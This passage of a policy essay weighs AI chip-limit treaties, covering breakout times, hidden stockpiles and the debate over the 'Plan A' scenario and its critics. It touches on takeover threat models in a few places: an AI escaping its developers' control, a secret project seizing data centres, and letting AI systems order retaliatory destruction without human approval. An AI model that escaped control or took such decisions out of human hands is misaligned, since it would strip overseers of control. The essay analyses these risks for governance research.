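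The timing is doubtful because the model assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year even for the small budget, which the later experiments by Gundlach and a different group of colleagues contradict. The data on real models were also inconclusive, and by one rough measure the gap between small and large training runs was constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that their result might not hold for models that learn from their own attempts at tasks instead of from human text.

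Even if the gap closes, a model that nearly matches the frontier using little compute isn't necessarily dangerous. If a treaty kept the frontier well below the forbidden capability, small developers could catch up without weakening the treaty much. The limits fail if a model trained with that little compute reaches the forbidden capability, and that depends on how far algorithms can ultimately improve, which nobody knows. A government might therefore learn that its ceiling was too high only after somebody had trained such a model on hardware that inspectors weren't counting.

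## Choosing between a small stock and a large monitored one

Low ceilings require countries to give up most of their chips and then, as algorithms improve, most of what is left. The parties could instead let countries keep their chips and buy more, provided that all the chips are in data centres where inspectors can control their use. However, a country with a large monitored stock could break out faster than one with a small stock, so other governments would have to notice the breakout and stop it almost at once.

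### Plan A, the case for large stocks

The most detailed argument for large stocks is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. It describes a US–Chinese deal to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) from 2030 to 2040.

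Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They then trace the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. By the scenario's estimate, the governments could find 98.5% of them. Each country moves these chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors can check how the chips are being used. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

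AI companies keep training and selling models at these sites, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. They must also publish their research. The plan is for most progress to come from additional chips instead of better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AI systems reach about the level of the best human experts, and those systems spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

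Astral Codex Ten also argues that agreements tend to collapse, which is a reason not to wait for decades with few chips. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran deal barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement is likely to fail eventually, its members should use the time they have to make progress on safety.

### What happens if the deal collapses

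Tom Davidson makes the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder piled up around a fire. Rules prevent anyone from using them for an intelligence explosion, but countries could switch them to that work immediately if the deal collapsed.

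The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* disputes these times because more chips can't speed up some steps, such as waiting a week for the result of an experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day. But even if a year of progress took two months, other governments would have far less time than the ten months they needed in the earlier base case.

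Banned algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and the deal's members decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies than when the deal began would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

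The AI Futures Project proposes making the extra chips easy to destroy. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, says that data centres built after the deal should not survive its collapse. Any new race would then begin with roughly the compute the world had before the deal. The scenario calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

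Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough, since detecting the violation and destroying the chips could each take days. The approach also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could stop Europe without the other's help.

His greatest worry is that governments would choose not to destroy the chips. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would have to expect to lose its own, at an enormous cost to its economy. It would also fall further behind, because each country keeps some chips in storage where the other can't destroy them, in proportion to what it had before the deal. After the destruction, China's compute would drop from about half the American total to a tenth. China might therefore prefer to join the race.

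By the late 2030s, factories full of robots could quickly replace destroyed data centres, so the other country would have to destroy the factories too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then lead to the destruction of most of the industry in both countries.

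The authors take the objection seriously. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones, while rejecting another critic's account of the proposal. They have also expressed interest in a version of Plan A that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, and acknowledge that this version would be easier to enforce.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulating AI research could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use, but academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. By the time American regulators have raised this with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Governments would find it easier to control chips and chip factories,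 because these are physical objects.

### Testing a small stock against hidden chips

A low ceiling protects against an open breakout only if it covers nearly all of a country's chips. In the branch of Plan A where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100e. That is more than 12 times the illustrative ceiling of 40,000, a ceiling that would give a year of warning for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could finish that run in 29 days, even if China had given up every chip it declared.

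That 500,000 is consistent with the claim that governments could trace 98.5% of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, and governments might fail to find up to 1.5% of them, or three million. The 500,000 is what one secret project has in one version of the scenario, and it amounts to 0.25% of the world's chips.

The paper's 80% range for what China could divert without the United States getting clear evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total. For a stock of 200 million H100e, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 500,000 figure is towards the lower end of this range, and three million is just above the top.

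The percentage also depends on whose chips it describes. Astral Codex Ten applies the 1.5% to China's own chips as well as to the world's. Forethought gives China's share before the deal as 8%, or 16 million H100e out of 200 million. Hiding 1.5% of China's stock would provide only 240,000 H100e, and hiding 500,000 would require about 3%. A treaty should state its tracing target as a number of chips, because 1.5% can mean 240,000 or three million.

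The scenario's 200 million is itself a projection. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027, with the total growing 2.25-fold a year. Another year at that rate gives 225 million, close to the scenario's figure.

An earlier agreement would leave fewer chips to hide, but still too many for a ceiling of 40,000. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 0.25% had escaped the count, the hidden total would have been 50,000. To keep it to 40,000, inspectors would have had to trace 99.8% of all chips, or 99.98% if there had been 200 million.

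The table shows how much the result depends on the endpoint. The third column gives the amount a country could declare if the parties assumed it was hiding another 500,000 H100e.

| Endpoint (FLOP) | One-year ceiling (H100e) | Ceiling on declared chips (H100e) | Time for the hidden chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | none | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | none | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 million | 3.5 million | 8 years |
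| 2 × 10²⁹ | 15.9 million | 15.4 million | 32 years |

*Illustration only: 40% utilisation, no stored weights and no improvement in algorithms.*

No ceiling on declared chips can guarantee a year of breakout time for the two smaller endpoints, while for the largest, the hidden chips lower the ceiling by only 3%. Small stocks are therefore least reliable when the parties would need them most, which is when the dangerous model takes little compute to train.

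Plan A estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is consistent with the 29 days, because a decisive advantage is much harder to reach than a training run the size of Grok 4's. Over ten years, 500,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 126 times as much as that run. A reader in the discussion says that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If the project couldn't replace them, it could do only about half as much.

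### The trade-off at low numbers

Suppose the endpoint is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a country has 500,000 hidden H100e. In an open breakout, it would use these together with its declared chips.

| Declared chips (H100e) | Open breakout time | Hidden chips per 100 declared |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 7.3 years | 1,250 |
| 500,000 | 4 years | 100 |
| 3.5 million | 1 year | 14 |
| 50 million | 29 days | 1 |
| 200 million | 1 week | 0.25 |

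*Illustration only: other inputs as in the previous table.*

A small declared stock makes an open breakout slow, but the hidden chips then make up a large share of the country's compute. The hidden chips make little difference when the declared stock is large, but an open breakout then takes days or weeks. The secret project would need eight years on its own in every row.

Cutting the declared stock also brings less and less benefit. Once a country has as many declared chips as hidden ones, giving up all its declared chips can at most double its breakout time. Below that level, the parties would gain more by searching for hidden chips than by lowering the limit on declared ones.

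The AI Futures Project raised the same trade-off when a reader proposed dismantling the chip supply chain. It replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone has powerful AI, but might give it a large one if everyone else had given up their chips. Negotiations to restart AI might last until 2040 while the secret project improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold. The secret project could then be within a few years of automating AI research, with no comparable AI to oppose it.

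The reader thought this unlikely, because a government that had watched its rivals destroy their own chipmaking machines would believe they were serious, and would probably expect them to bomb any secret project they discovered. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%. Another participant replied that each country would still have a reason to cheat, however dangerous it thought AI was, because it could always gain an advantage by going slightly further than its rival.

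The reader also argued that large stocks make a secret project more dangerous. If the project built an AI smarter than anyone else's, it could try to seize part of the enormous data centres and use the existing robots and drones. If these didn't exist, the project would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice.

A large declared stock of chips therefore helps against only some dangers. It makes a secret project less likely to dominate other countries, because those countries have strong AI too. But it doesn't help contain a model that escapes its developers' control, and such a model could be just as dangerous if it came from the world's smallest project.

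The scenario's authors consider collapse much more likely than successful cheating. In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimates a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would have about 30 times less compute than leading AI companies had before the deal. The same author also gives about a 50% chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly degraded by 2040. By these estimates, large stocks worsen the more likely danger, which is collapse. But the 10% is low partly because Plan A slows algorithmic progress, so it might not apply to an agreement that lets research continue.

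The AI Futures Project argues on its blog that such a small chance of success would make a secret project not worth attempting. A reader objected that China might gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States. The objection is persuasive if the penalty for getting caught is small. Under Plan A, the penalty could be the loss of nearly all China's data centres, but only if the United States carried out its threat.

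### What each choice costs

At OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, a ceiling of 40,000 H100e would serve about 23 million people, while the ceiling of 3.5 million H100e in the row that gives a year of warning would serve about two billion. How much a country gives up by keeping a small stock therefore depends mostly on the endpoint, and if the endpoint is large, the loss could be modest.

Compensation varies in the same way. At roughly $30,000 for an H100 in 2025, the United States would give up about $420 billion of chips to cut its stock from 14 million to 40,000, and China would give up about $80 billion. With a ceiling of 3.5 million, the United States would give up about $315 billion and China nothing, because it has only about 2.8 million chips. These figures leave out buildings, power supplies and lost profits, and they overstate the value of older chips.

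Monitoring the chips would cost much less than buying them all from their owners. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the Plan A estimates as a few billion dollars for the first monitoring hardware, and then an extra 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. Monitoring would still be much cheaper if these estimates were ten times too low.

The larger difference is in what countries would give up. In Plan A the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and governments pay citizens a share of the proceeds because few people still have jobs. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* lists several critics who think such growth is unrealistic. If they are right, a country with few chips would give up much less by signing.

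Allowing a large stock of computing power would still shock investors. The reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain first guessed that doing so would cause a stock market crash at most twice as bad as Plan A's. Others objected that delaying rapid growth by a century is far worse for investors than delaying it by ten years. He then estimated that Plan A's initial crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling, since Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown that investors couldn't be sure would end. In both cases, companies would lobby hard against signing.

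A small stock burdens countries mostly when they sign, while a large one burdens them mostly if the deal collapses, because they then have to choose between destroying much of their economy and allowing a very fast race. A government that expects to be out of office by then may favor a large stock more than it should.

Davidson's main argument for starting with fewer chips is that this choice is easier to reverse than building a large stock. Countries can build more data centres later if limiting hardware turns out to be a mistake, though this takes a while. But if they have already built enormous data centres and then learn that nobody can reliably destroy them in time, they have to persuade the owners to give up some of the most valuable property in the world. He notes that Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips,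 and expects much stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy.

This argument is strongest for a freeze on new chips and weakest for destroying the factories that make them. The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain expected rebuilding it and training advanced AI again to take 10 to 20 years. He saw the delay as an advantage, because a collapsed agreement could be revived in the meantime. But people would face the same delay if they learned that advanced AI was safe after all.

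### Mixed designs

Some designs restrict how countries use a large stock. Kokotajlo suggests that governments could require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. This would slow progress while companies obeyed the rule. But in a breakout, a state could quintuple its research compute in a day. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would make the research about three times faster. The rule therefore adds no breakout time, for the same reason that limits on individual training runs don't.

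The Plan A scenario also uses *cap-and-trade* to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. The parties fix a total, and countries buy and sell permits within it. A treaty could apply the same system to chips, so that the countries that valued them most could buy other countries' shares. But each permit a country bought would shorten its breakout time, so every country would still need its own maximum.

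Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a similar rule for consumer hardware. If production were on course to reach about twice current levels, Plan A would bring consumer chips under cap-and-trade, or have manufacturers redesign them so nobody could use them to train AI. At current growth rates, that would not happen until the mid-2030s. Without a rule like this, ordinary computers could slowly add to the uncounted stock.

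The MIRI draft from Scher and colleagues also lets countries keep their existing chips, subject to monitoring. If the draft's council uses its power to cap chip production, this approach avoids Plan A's growing stockpile.

A state could also keep a small stock at home and a larger one in a country that can switch it off. Suppose it has 20,000 H100e at home and a million abroad, and the host takes a week to cut the connection. In that week the foreign chips could do almost half of the stand-in run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the state brought the half-trained model home, the chips there would need about another year to finish it. The state could therefore use 25 times as many chips as the simple ceiling allows, with the same warning period. But if the host took two weeks, the breakout would take less than a month. The guarantee would depend on one government acting within days, much as it does in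 Plan A.

Davidson proposes instead to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. He admits that software progress may favour smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, whereas companies with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text. Secret projects could also copy the software. Developers could reduce this risk by improving security and choosing methods that work only at large scale or on particular hardware. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with the freeze.

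A freeze would cost much less than a deep cut, because nobody would have to give up any chips at first. If an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips that countries already have, a freeze would also provide a one-year warning period on the first day. Better software would shorten that period. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, and this helped research as much as tripling the number of chips, the warning period would fall to about five and a half months by the end of that year. A 1.5-fold improvement would leave nine months. The parties would therefore have to lower the ceiling on chips as software improved, or allow software to improve only as fast as they could shorten their response time.

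The freeze still looks like the best place to start. It stops the stockpile from growing while inspectors find out how many chips are missing, and the parties need that number to judge whether a deep cut would achieve anything. They could also pause new chip factories without dismantling the old ones, so a mistake would take a few years to correct instead of 10 to 20.
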